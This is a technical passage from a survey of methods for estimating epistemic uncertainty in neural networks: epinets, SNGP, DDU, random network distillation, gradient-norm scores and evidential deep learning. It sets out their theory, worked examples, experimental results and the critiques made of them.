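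The random convolutional networks that take pixels as input partly protect the ImageNet epinet. The learnable part receives only the features, so it can cancel only the average of these networks' outputs over photographs with the same features. The difference between each photograph's output and that average remains. Suppose these outputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between any two rabbit photographs and 0.5 between a rabbit and the cat. With many rabbits in the training data, the remaining variance is about 0.1 for a rabbit and 0.9 for the cat, so the cat stands out. If the correlation between the cat and a rabbit is also 0.9, the remaining variance is about 0.1 for both.

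The defence therefore works only if a random network's outputs differ more between a cat and a rabbit than between two rabbits. Training does not ensure this, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected that small random image networks were poor prior functions in some of their tests.

Reading the raw input is also harder for text. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024), which proposes a competing method, leaves the epinet out of a language task because the epinet's learnable part and prior function need the raw input, which is difficult to arrange with Transformers, the networks behind current language models. Asghari and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having both parts read only the last layer, but this leaves their reward model unprotected against merged features. However, the reward model updates its features as preferences arrive, and a language model trained on varied text probably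 merges fewer inputs than a classifier of rabbits and ducks. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

An epinet's information about epistemic uncertainty comes from a prior whose scale the experimenters choose or tune, as in an ensemble with prior functions. But in an epinet, the base network's features largely determine which new inputs count as similar to the training data.

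## Distance, density and gradient scores from one trained network

With epinets and prior functions, researchers generate many predictions for an input and measure how much those predictions vary. They can also compute a single score for each input and interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, without generating multiple predictions. The table lists four such scores.

| Score | Input | Computation | Output |
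|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Hidden features | Gaussian process in place of the last layer | Variance of the class scores |
| DDU | Hidden features | One Gaussian fitted to each class | Density (low means unfamiliar) |
| Random network distillation | Raw input | Imitation of a fixed random network | Squared error of the imitation |
| Gradient norm | Raw input and trained weights | Derivative of the prediction with respect to each weight | Sum of the squared derivatives |

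SNGP, DDU and random network distillation mainly measure how unfamiliar an input is. The gradient norm measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the weights.

### A last layer that measures distance

An ordinary classifier becomes more confident as an input's features move away from the boundary between classes, even if they also move away from all the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, replace its last layer with a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that give similar outputs to similar inputs. They call the method SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. The similarity of two feature vectors h and h′ is

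k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

With a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free training example, the variance at distance d from that example is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2, so the variance approaches its prior value far from the data.

An exact Gaussian process takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of examples. SNGP instead passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, Φ(x), and applies a linear layer to the result. For two classes and a prior variance of 1 for each output weight, the variance of the score at x is

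Φ(x)ᵀ (I + Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Φ(x)

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. The algorithm accumulates the sum during the last pass through the data. By default, it then shrinks the class scores where the variance is large, which moves the probabilities towards equality.

Because of the factor p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), the variance depends on the predictions for the training examples as well as on distance. A training example with a prediction of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with a prediction of 0.99. SNGP also treats the hidden layers as known. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it misses disagreement between the solutions that separate training runs might reach.

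Liu and colleagues justify the emphasis on distance with a worst-case argument. Training data don't constrain the true probabilities outside the region they cover, so to limit its worst possible loss there, a predictor should give every class the same probability. To do that, it must detect when an input is outside the region. Liu and colleagues assume that any probabilities are possible there, but acknowledge that this is too pessimistic when an unfamiliar class resembles a known one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck.

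### Feature collapse and spectral normalization

A Gaussian process on the last layer can only measure distances between features, so it shares the weakness of an epinet on frozen features: a cat with the same features as a rabbit is at distance zero from familiar data. Researchers call this *feature collapse*. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) and SNGP both try to prevent it by keeping distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

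L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops trivial changes to an input from moving its features far.

*Spectral normalization* rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. By itself this gives only the upper bound. The lower bound also needs *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, and α is below 1, then

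‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖

so the block can't map two different inputs to the same point. But the factors multiply from block to block. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network may still shrink a distance by a factor of 1,024 or stretch it by a factor of 58. The theorem rules out exact collapse, but it allows a cat to end up very close to the rabbits.

The theorem also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but most networks compress their inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately, and they warn that too strict a limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which hurts accuracy. Distance between raw inputs is also a questionable standard, because two photographs of the same rabbit at opposite edges of the frame can differ in more pixels than photographs of a rabbit and a cat in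 the same pose.

In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, SNGP needed both spectral normalization and the Gaussian process. Without the Gaussian process, the network made confident predictions far from the data. It also made confident predictions for some unfamiliar points when spectral normalization was removed, because their features had collapsed onto those of familiar points.

### The density of hidden features

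Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a well-behaved feature space makes the Gaussian process unnecessary. Their method, DDU, keeps an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, one pass through the data gives the mean and covariance of the features in each class. The density at a new input's features z is

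q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z | y)

where q(y) is the share of class y in the training data and q(z | y) is that class's Gaussian density. A low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty; *probly* (2026), a software library, uses the negative logarithm so that higher scores mean more uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax output serves as the aleatoric estimate, which DDU trusts only where the density is high. (Posterior Networks, an evidential method, also use feature densities, and some predictors of excess loss take a density as an input.)

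Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each score picked out images from other datasets. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

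DDU matched the ensemble here with one network. It did much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. Its AUROC there with a ResNet-50 was 0.594, still above the 0.555 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, its AUROC fell to 0.517, close to chance and below the ensemble's 0.566.

A more direct test of whether DDU separates the two kinds of uncertainty used a pool of handwritten digits with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. An algorithm repeatedly chose which images to have labelled. The network reached 70 percent accuracy with 240 labels when the algorithm chose by density, but never got much above 50 percent when it chose by softmax entropy. Entropy stays high for ambiguous digits no matter how many the network has seen, so it is a poor guide to which labels would help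 the network learn.

Density is an odd measure of ignorance because it stops changing once the Gaussians are well estimated. It must integrate to 1, so a million examples can give the same score as ten thousand from the same distribution. Mukhoti and colleagues found that density rose with the size of the training set, but they retrained the network each time, which also changed the features.

Feature scores can fail badly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by the distance from their features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the features' covariance. The AUROC was 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its residual connections did not keep their features apart.

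In larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen to detect one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds. Choosing them well therefore requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which are supposed to be unknown in advance.

### The error in imitating a random network

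*Random network distillation* avoids the classifier's features altogether. A fixed network g with random weights takes the raw input and outputs K numbers, and a second network u learns to reproduce them on the training inputs. The score for a new input is the average squared error:

(1/K) Σₖ (uₖ(x) − gₖ(x))²

The score is the imitation error, which should be small near the training inputs and larger elsewhere. The procedure doesn't use the classifier's labels, so randomizing them would leave the score unchanged. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) relates the method to ensembles with prior functions. If every training target is zero, the trainable network in such an ensemble must learn to cancel its prior function, and the remainder is the imitation error. The score therefore represents uncertainty about a function that is zero at every training input.

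Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, prove that estimates of this kind never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian. The main idea is simple when the random target f is a draw from a Gaussian process and the Bayesian has that same process as a prior. Suppose both the imitator and the Bayesian know only f's values at the training inputs. The Bayesian's best guess at a new input x is the posterior mean m(x), and the imitator outputs u(x). Averaged over the targets that agree with those values,

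E[(u(x) − f(x))²] = Var(f(x)) + (u(x) − m(x))²

The last term can't be negative, so the average error is at least the posterior variance. For a Gaussian process, that variance depends on where the training inputs are but not on the values observed there. This is why an imitation task with made-up targets can give information about the real one.

The guarantee holds only on average over random targets. With a single target, even a perfect imitator's squared error on one output is less than a tenth of the posterior variance about a quarter of the time. Averaging over many outputs or targets makes such underestimates less likely. The guarantee also requires the targets to be as noisy as the real labels. In the earlier example of one weight and three noisy observations at x = 1, the Bayesian variance at that input is 1/4, but an imitator of noise-free targets can reach an error of 0 there.

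A score that was always huge would be conservative, so Ciosek and colleagues also prove that their estimates converge to zero as data accumulate. Both results depend on the chosen prior. If the prior makes functions too smooth, the Bayesian posterior is overconfident, and the bound does not prevent the estimates from being overconfident too.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, half the expected squared error between the imitator and its target equals the variance of a deep ensemble of the same design. The factor of one half arises because the random initializations of the target and the imitator both contribute to the error. With K outputs, half the squared-error score has the same distribution as the variance computed from K + 1 ensemble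 members. If the target is specially constructed, the errors follow a Bayesian posterior instead.

These results rely on infinite width, where networks don't learn new features and outputs that share hidden layers behave as if they were independent. In this limit, the ensemble's variance also doesn't depend on the labels. Practical classifiers learn features from their labels, so members of an ensemble can disagree for reasons that random network distillation cannot detect.

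### The size of the gradient

The gradient norm needs no special training and no second network. Let θ* be the trained weights, p the predicted probability of a given label, and g the gradient of p with respect to the weights at θ*. For weights close to θ*,

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

so the variance of p over the posterior is approximately gᵀ Cov(θ) g. The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute for a large network. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* therefore assumes that all weights have the same posterior variance σ² and are uncorrelated. The variance of p becomes σ²‖g‖², and since σ² is unknown, the score is simply ‖g‖². The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p).

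A practical reason to assume equal variances is that the training data of most large language models are unavailable, so anyone estimating the covariance must use other text. In an experiment with a small language model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, covariances estimated from a single subject area made the model look too certain about that area. Assuming equal variances preserved the ranking of inputs better than any of these estimates did.

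Assuming equal variances for all weights discards information about how much data each weight has received. Suppose a model has a separate weight θ for each of two coins, with the probability of heads given by p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). One coin has landed heads in 5 of 10 tosses and the other in 5,000 of 10,000. Both weights are 0 and both gradients are 0.25, so the coins get the same score of 0.0625. But with a uniform prior on p, the posterior variance is about 0.019 for the first coin and 0.000025 for the second. The effect may be milder in a large network whose inputs share their weights.

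The score was compared with Monte Carlo references, which draw many weight settings from the posterior of a small model. The rank correlation, for which 1 means an identical ordering of inputs, ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across six classification problems. On a nonlinear regression problem it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a method that estimates the covariance from the curvature of the loss. As networks grew to about a million weights, agreement first fell and then recovered to 0.87. This is encouraging, but no such reference exists for the language models in the next experiment, which had billions of weights.

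That experiment used the scores to predict whether four language models had answered questions correctly. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric estimate, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Model's own assessment of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |

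The gradient norm alone was close to chance on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, combining it with the aleatoric estimate gave the best result, though only slightly better than the aleatoric estimate alone. Computing the gradient norm was 46 to 107 times faster than the competing methods, which sample several answers. A plausible explanation for the weak result on TriviaQA is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer, so small changes to its weights don't change the answer. Because σ² is unknown, scores from different models are not comparable. A classifier trained on three models to recognize correct answers did no better than chance on the fourth.

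### When novelty and ignorance come apart

Suppose a model can only fit straight lines, and it learns to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit from exact readings between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius. At 500 degrees Celsius, far from all the training data, a Gaussian process with the kernel above would return to its prior variance, and a density fitted to the readings would be almost zero. But the only line that fits the readings gives 932 degrees Fahrenheit, so high confidence in that prediction is justified.

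If the temperature model's theories included curves, the same readings would not determine the answer at 500 degrees. Whether an unfamiliar input implies ignorance therefore depends on which theories remain plausible. The worst-case argument for SNGP allows every theory outside the training region, while the temperature model allows only one.

*An Isotropic Approach* claims that linear classifiers cannot be very uncertain far from their boundary, which is true only if the data determine the boundary well. Take a classifier with p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and a posterior for w with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At x = 10, the variance of p is about 0.11, because there is about a 16 percent chance that w is negative, which would reverse the predicted class. The first-order formula gives a variance of only 0.0000002, because at w = 1 the prediction is nearly certain and the gradient is close to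 zero.

Theories can also disagree about familiar inputs. Suppose 1,000 patients have taken a drug without a severe reaction, and the next patient matches them in every recorded respect. According to one theory, the drug never causes such a reaction, and according to another, it does so in one patient in 1,000. Under the second theory, the probability of this record is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so if the two theories started out equally probable, the second still has a posterior probability of about 27 percent. Because the new patient matches the earlier ones, the density is high and the distance is low. An imitator of a random network has had 1,000 examples from which to learn the right output, so its error is low, and the gradient is tiny because the predicted probability is close to 0. All four scores would therefore indicate little epistemic uncertainty, although the theories disagree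 about whether the drug carries any risk of a severe reaction.

Success at detecting images from other datasets is therefore mainly evidence that a score measures novelty. Such a score can be useful, since an unfamiliar input is often a good reason to ask a human. But a system that treats a low novelty score as evidence of safety would approve the drug for this patient without considering the theory under which the drug is dangerous.

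SNGP, DDU and random network distillation base their estimates of epistemic uncertainty on where the training inputs lie and on an assumption about how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from them. That assumption comes from the kernel in SNGP, the fitted Gaussians in DDU and the random target in random network distillation. The gradient norm depends on the trained weights and on the assumption that all of them are equally uncertain.

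## Evidential deep learning and the case against it

*Evidential deep learning* trains a single network to output a second-order distribution directly. It needs no ensemble, random index or second network, and learns from ordinary data with one label per input. Critics object that such data cannot determine how wide the distribution should be.

### Labels as counts of evidence

Suppose a Bayesian wants to know how likely a random person is to label a certain drawing "rabbit", and she starts with a uniform prior. After r answers of "rabbit" and d answers of "duck", her posterior is the Dirichlet distribution Dir(1 + r, 1 + d). Seven rabbits and three ducks give Dir(8, 4), under which the probability of "rabbit" has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Each answer adds 1 to the parameter of its class, so the parameters show both how much evidence she has and which label it favors.

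Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in 2018 that a network should output these parameters itself. For K classes, the network computes K numbers e₁, …, e_K, called *evidence*, none of which can be negative. Then

αₖ = eₖ + 1 and S = α₁ + … + α_K

and the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is K/S, which is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows. With evidence of 7 for "rabbit" and 3 for "duck", it is 2/12, or 0.17. Other researchers use the variance or the mutual information of the same Dirichlet distribution.

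The network can't get these parameters by counting answers, as the Bayesian does, because a typical training image comes with one label and no record of how much evidence the network should assign to it. The loss therefore has to determine the amount of evidence.

### The loss and the regularizer

One of the original losses is the squared error between the class probabilities and the observed label, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, give it in closed form:

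Σₖ (yₖ − αₖ/S)² + Σₖ αₖ(S − αₖ)/(S²(S + 1))

Here yₖ is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the error of the average prediction, and the second is the variance of the class probabilities.

A regularizer discourages evidence for the wrong classes. It is λ times the KL divergence from Dir(α̃) to the uniform distribution Dir(1, …, 1), where α̃ is a copy of α with the observed class's parameter set to 1. λ is small at first so that the network can learn to classify before the penalty takes full effect. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual schedule as λ = min(1, t/10), where t is the number of passes through the data.

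Suppose the label is "rabbit" and the network outputs evidence of 8 for "rabbit" and 1 for "duck", so that α = (9, 2). The squared error of the average is 0.066 and the variance is 0.025, for a total of 0.091. The regularizer leaves out the evidence for "rabbit" and compares Dir(1, 2) with Dir(1, 1), which gives a divergence of 0.193 nats. This adds 0.019 to the loss on the first pass and 0.193 from the tenth pass onwards.

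Many later versions use log loss instead of squared error and apply the penalty to the whole Dirichlet distribution, including the evidence for the observed class. These versions are easier to analyze, and most of the theory below concerns them.

### Predicting numbers

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues extended the method to continuous outcomes in 2020. An ordinary network for such outcomes outputs a mean μ and a noise variance σ². Theirs outputs four parameters, γ, ν, α and β, that specify a distribution over μ and σ². In this distribution, σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and given σ², μ is Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν.

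The output γ is the best guess, and ν acts as the number of observations behind it. If α is above 1, the two kinds of uncertainty are

aleatoric: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1)

epistemic: Var(μ) = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν measurements is the variance of one measurement divided by ν.

The training loss is the negative log of the probability density that the network assigns to the observed outcome, plus a regularizer based on the amount of evidence. The density comes from averaging a Gaussian over the four-parameter distribution, which gives a Student's t-distribution, similar to a Gaussian but with heavier tails.

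### Prior Networks and Posterior Networks

Malinin and Gales introduced *Prior Networks* in 2018. The designer specifies the target distribution for every training example. For a familiar example, the target is a uniform Dirichlet with a large number, such as 100 or 1,000, added to the parameter of the observed class. The training data also include unfamiliar examples, for which the target is the uniform Dirichlet, so the network learns to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

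The first version minimized the KL divergence from the target to the network's output, which can make label ambiguity look like epistemic uncertainty. Suppose people are evenly split over how to label a drawing and the added number is 100. Half of the targets are Dir(101, 1) and half are Dir(1, 101), so the network fits a mixture that resembles the two-headed or two-tailed coin. The best fit is about Dir(0.21, 0.21), which has peaks near 0 and 1. By the variance formula, 70 percent of the uncertainty about the drawing is epistemic, although all of it should be aleatoric. Shen and colleagues note that this version can also lose accuracy. A later version avoids the problem by reversing the direction of the divergence.

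*Posterior Networks*, introduced by Charpentier and colleagues in 2020, do without unfamiliar examples. They compute evidence from the density of hidden features, much as DDU does:

αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · q(z | k)

where Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, z stands for the input's features, and q(z | k) is their estimated density in that class. Far from the training data the density approaches 0, and the distribution returns to the uniform prior.

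These methods have different motivations, but their losses are closely related. Shen and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, three of these losses are equivalent on familiar data: the reversed loss for Prior Networks, the loss for Posterior Networks, and a loss that other researchers derived from approximate Bayesian inference. The number that a Prior Network adds to the observed class corresponds to 1/λ in the other two.

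### What happens without a regularizer

Jürgens and colleagues divide evidential losses by when they average over the second-order distribution. An *inner* loss averages the predicted probabilities and then scores the result. An *outer* loss scores each possible probability separately and then averages the scores. Most regression methods use inner losses and most classification methods use outer ones.

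With a Dirichlet distribution and log loss, the inner loss for label y is −ln(α_y/S), which depends only on the ratio of α_y to S. If the label is "rabbit", Dir(7, 3) and Dir(700, 300) both have a loss of 0.36 nats, but their standard deviations for the probability of "rabbit" are 0.14 and 0.014. Their Theorem 3.2 states the general result that many second-order distributions give the same prediction, so minimizing the loss does not select one of them, as with marginal log loss.

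The four-parameter regression network has the same defect. A t-distribution has three parameters and the network has four outputs, so β and ν can change together without affecting the prediction. For example, take α = 2:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

Both rows give the same predicted distribution for the outcome and have the same loss on every dataset, but half of the uncertainty is epistemic in the first row and 1 percent is in the second.

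For count data, such as the number of calls in an hour, the usual choice of distributions makes the solution unique. But Jürgens and colleagues consider the resulting spread arbitrary here too. The loss selects whichever second-order distribution best fits the scatter of the counts, regardless of how much data the network has seen.

An outer loss has a different problem, which is that removing the second-order distribution's spread never increases the loss. An epinet's training loss has the same problem. If the label is "rabbit" and the second-order distribution gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average log loss is 0.40 nats, and putting all the weight on the mean, 0.7, lowers it to 0.36. According to Theorem 3.3, a sufficiently flexible network can therefore minimize its loss by putting all the weight on a single point at every training input. The network then shows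 no epistemic uncertainty, however few examples it has seen.

### The fixed target

Regularization prevents both failures, but then the regularizer determines how wide the distribution is. Shen and colleagues show exactly how in Theorem 5.1. The derivation for log loss takes only a few lines.

Consider one input for which the true probabilities of the labels are η = (η₁, …, η_K). Let q be the second-order distribution that the network outputs and p = (p₁, …, p_K) a vector of class probabilities drawn from it. Averaged over the labels that people give, the outer loss with its regularizer is

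−Σₖ ηₖ E_q[ln pₖ] + λ KL(q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The uniform density is a constant, so both terms fit inside one expectation:

λ E_q[ln q(p) − ln Πₖ pₖ^(ηₖ/λ)] + constant

The product in this expression is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ηₖ/λ, apart from a constant factor. The loss is therefore

λ KL(q ‖ Dir(1 + η/λ)) + constant

and its minimum is at q = Dir(1 + η/λ). The number of training examples does not appear in this formula.

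Suppose 70 percent of people see a rabbit in the drawing, so η = (0.7, 0.3). With λ = 0.1 the target is Dir(8, 4), and with λ = 0.01 it is Dir(71, 31). The table compares the standard deviations of these targets with those of Bayesian posteriors computed from a uniform prior and labels in the same proportions.

| Labels for the drawing | Bayesian | Target with λ = 0.1 | Target with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
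| 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.13 | 0.045 |

The target is the posterior of someone who has seen exactly 1/λ labels for the drawing. A designer who knew that every input had the equivalent of 1,000 labels could set λ = 0.001 and get the right answer. But real datasets contain many examples of some things and few of others, and the same λ applies to all of them. Jürgens and colleagues describe the regularizer as setting a budget of epistemic uncertainty for the training inputs. Their Theorem 3.4 is weaker than the fixed-target theorem because it shows only that the budget is wrong for some value of λ at some input.

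The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ. A label with η = (0.7, 0.3) has a true variance of 0.21, but the expected variance under the target is 0.184 for λ = 1, 0.205 for λ = 0.1 and 0.2095 for λ = 0.01. The error is small here unless λ is large, but aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to describe how the label is drawn, so its estimate should not change with a training setting.

The theorem describes the best output for a flexible network with unlimited data, so a real network may not reach it. The formula also requires log loss and a penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution. With squared error, the target is still fixed but has no simple formula. The original regularizer can allow a collapse because it exempts the evidence for the observed class. If every label for an input is "rabbit", the penalty never applies to the evidence for "rabbit", and the loss keeps falling as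 that evidence grows without limit.

### Why collapse and lasting uncertainty are compatible

Critics thus say both that evidential networks lose all their epistemic uncertainty and that they never lose it. The formula for the target shows that both criticisms describe the same fault, which is that the amount of data has no effect on the target. As λ approaches 0, the parameters 1 + η/λ grow without limit and the distribution shrinks to a point at η. For any fixed λ above 0, the spread stays positive. A Bayesian's spread, by contrast, is positive at first and shrinks as labels accumulate.

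Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made an early version of this criticism in 2022. They required epistemic uncertainty to fall as data accumulate and the second-order distribution to shrink to a point in the limit. They argued that a large λ violates the second requirement and a small positive λ violates the first.

Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of both claims mistakenly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0. For continuous distributions it is minus infinity. For example, a uniform distribution on an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which falls without limit as w shrinks. A regularizer that rewards entropy therefore puts an infinite penalty on complete collapse, so any positive λ stops the distribution from shrinking to a point. As a result, the claim about small λ no longer holds as stated, and the claim about large λ becomes stronger.

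### Scoring a distribution with one label

In 2023, Bengs and colleagues asked whether a better loss could remedy this. A *scoring rule* assigns a loss to a prediction once the outcome is known, and it is *proper* if reporting one's true beliefs minimizes the expected loss. Log loss is proper for ordinary probabilities. Shen and colleagues summarize the result as showing that there is virtually no proper scoring rule for second-order distributions, even if one assumes that a true second-order distribution exists.

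The two coins from the first section show the main reason. Let L(Q, heads) and L(Q, tails) be the losses for reporting the second-order distribution Q before a single toss. For the fair coin, the expected loss is

½ L(Q, heads) + ½ L(Q, tails)

The expected loss is the same for the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, because heads and tails are again equally likely. Any report that is best for one coin is also best for the other, so no rule of this form can give someone a strict incentive to report the two coins differently.

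Shen and colleagues point out that the result covers only losses that compare the second-order distribution with a label. It does not apply to ensemble distillation, which compares that distribution with a collection of predictions that show a spread. By the fixed-target theorem, regularized evidential training also amounts to fitting a whole distribution, but the designer chooses the width of that distribution by setting λ. Collecting several labels for the same input also avoids the limitation, because two tosses can distinguish the coins.

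### A comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues propose a *reference distribution* for judging whether an evidential network's spread is the right size. It is the distribution of an ordinary network's prediction for the input of interest over all possible training sets of the same size drawn from the same source, with the network trained anew on each. For a simple estimate of the rabbit probability from 1,000 labels, the reference distribution's standard deviation would be 0.014, about the same as the Bayesian's.

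Calculating the reference requires unlimited new training sets, so the experimenters used artificial data. Each input was a number x between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls back to 0.5. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference, they repeated the training on 100 new datasets. The evidential networks had the same design, except that they output the two parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead of one probability.

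With an outer loss and no regularizer, the evidential networks had very narrow 95 percent intervals, as the collapse theorem predicts. With λ = 0.01, the intervals were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. The inner loss gave larger estimates in the plotted run, but these did not match the reference either. The distance from the reference was relatively large for all six values of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5, both where there were training data and where there were none. A second simulation with numerical outcomes supported these conclusions.

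The experimenters also trained 40 networks on one dataset of 1,000 examples, varying only the random starting weights. With the unregularized outer loss, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the unregularized inner loss, the parameters differed greatly between runs, because this loss does not favor any particular sum of the parameters. Regularization slowed the growth under the outer loss and reduced the variation under the inner loss. This fits the view of Jürgens and colleagues that the regularizer mainly serves to stabilize training.

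The mismatch at familiar inputs is the more convincing evidence. Where there are no data, the reference depends on how small networks of this design extrapolate, and retrained networks, like ensemble members, can all make the same mistake there. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference depends on the choice of network, loss and training method, and do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty.

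### Uncertainty and the size of the training set

The fixed-target theorem explains why epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant when Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on larger and larger samples of images. Test accuracy rose, so the networks were learning from the additional data. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, as the theorem predicts.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested how well these detected four kinds of unfamiliar image. Smaller values of λ always worked better. With λ = 0.0001, the target assigns every training image evidence equivalent to 10,000 labels, although each has only one. This setting represents epistemic uncertainty poorly, but it works for detection because it creates a large gap in evidence between familiar and unfamiliar images.

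For this reason, Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with *energy-based detectors*, which are classifiers trained to produce a large sum of exponentiated class scores for familiar inputs and a small one for unfamiliar inputs. Evidential training with a log loss has nearly the same goal, but uses the total evidence S instead of that sum. On this interpretation, S is a detection score, and the Dirichlet distribution adds little beyond convenient formulas.

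The comparison is closest for Prior Networks, which also train on unfamiliar examples. Without such examples, the loss requires high evidence at the training inputs but does not require low evidence elsewhere. The evidence for an unfamiliar input then depends on how the network extrapolates or, in a Posterior Network, on the density model. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, neither unfamiliar training examples nor density models gave a clear advantage. The benefit of unfamiliar examples varied with the network's design, and density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of feature dimensions.

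They argue that the underlying fault of these methods is using a single setting of the weights rather than a distribution over the settings consistent with the data. Their remedy, Bootstrap-Distill, obtains that distribution from many networks.

### Rankings and rules of thumb

Jürgens and colleagues also offer a partial defence of evidential networks. Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires knowing which inputs are more uncertain than others. If an evidential network assigns a standard deviation of 0.045 to every familiar drawing and 0.29 to every unfamiliar one, it will detect the unfamiliar ones perfectly, even if the correct value for the familiar drawings is 0.014. This probably explains why evidential networks have done well in tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

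If only the order of the numbers matters, the defence resolves the complaint that their scale is wrong, but it helps less with ranking familiar inputs. At the fixed target, the total S is K + 1/λ for every familiar input, so K/S is the same for a drawing with ten similar drawings in the training set as for one with ten thousand. The variance differs between familiar inputs only because their labels split differently. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.049 for a drawing that divides people evenly and 0.014 for one that 99 percent of people call a rabbit. Someone who used these numbers to decide which drawings need more labels would choose the ambiguous ones first, regardless of how many labels each kind already had.

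A second defence, that evidential uncertainty is a useful rule of thumb, comes from critics of the method, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin. Jürgens and colleagues report that this group's 2023 paper used theory and experiments to argue that evidential regression does not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, even with a regularizer. But according to *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026), the group holds that practitioners can still treat the result as a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty if they do not expect exact values.

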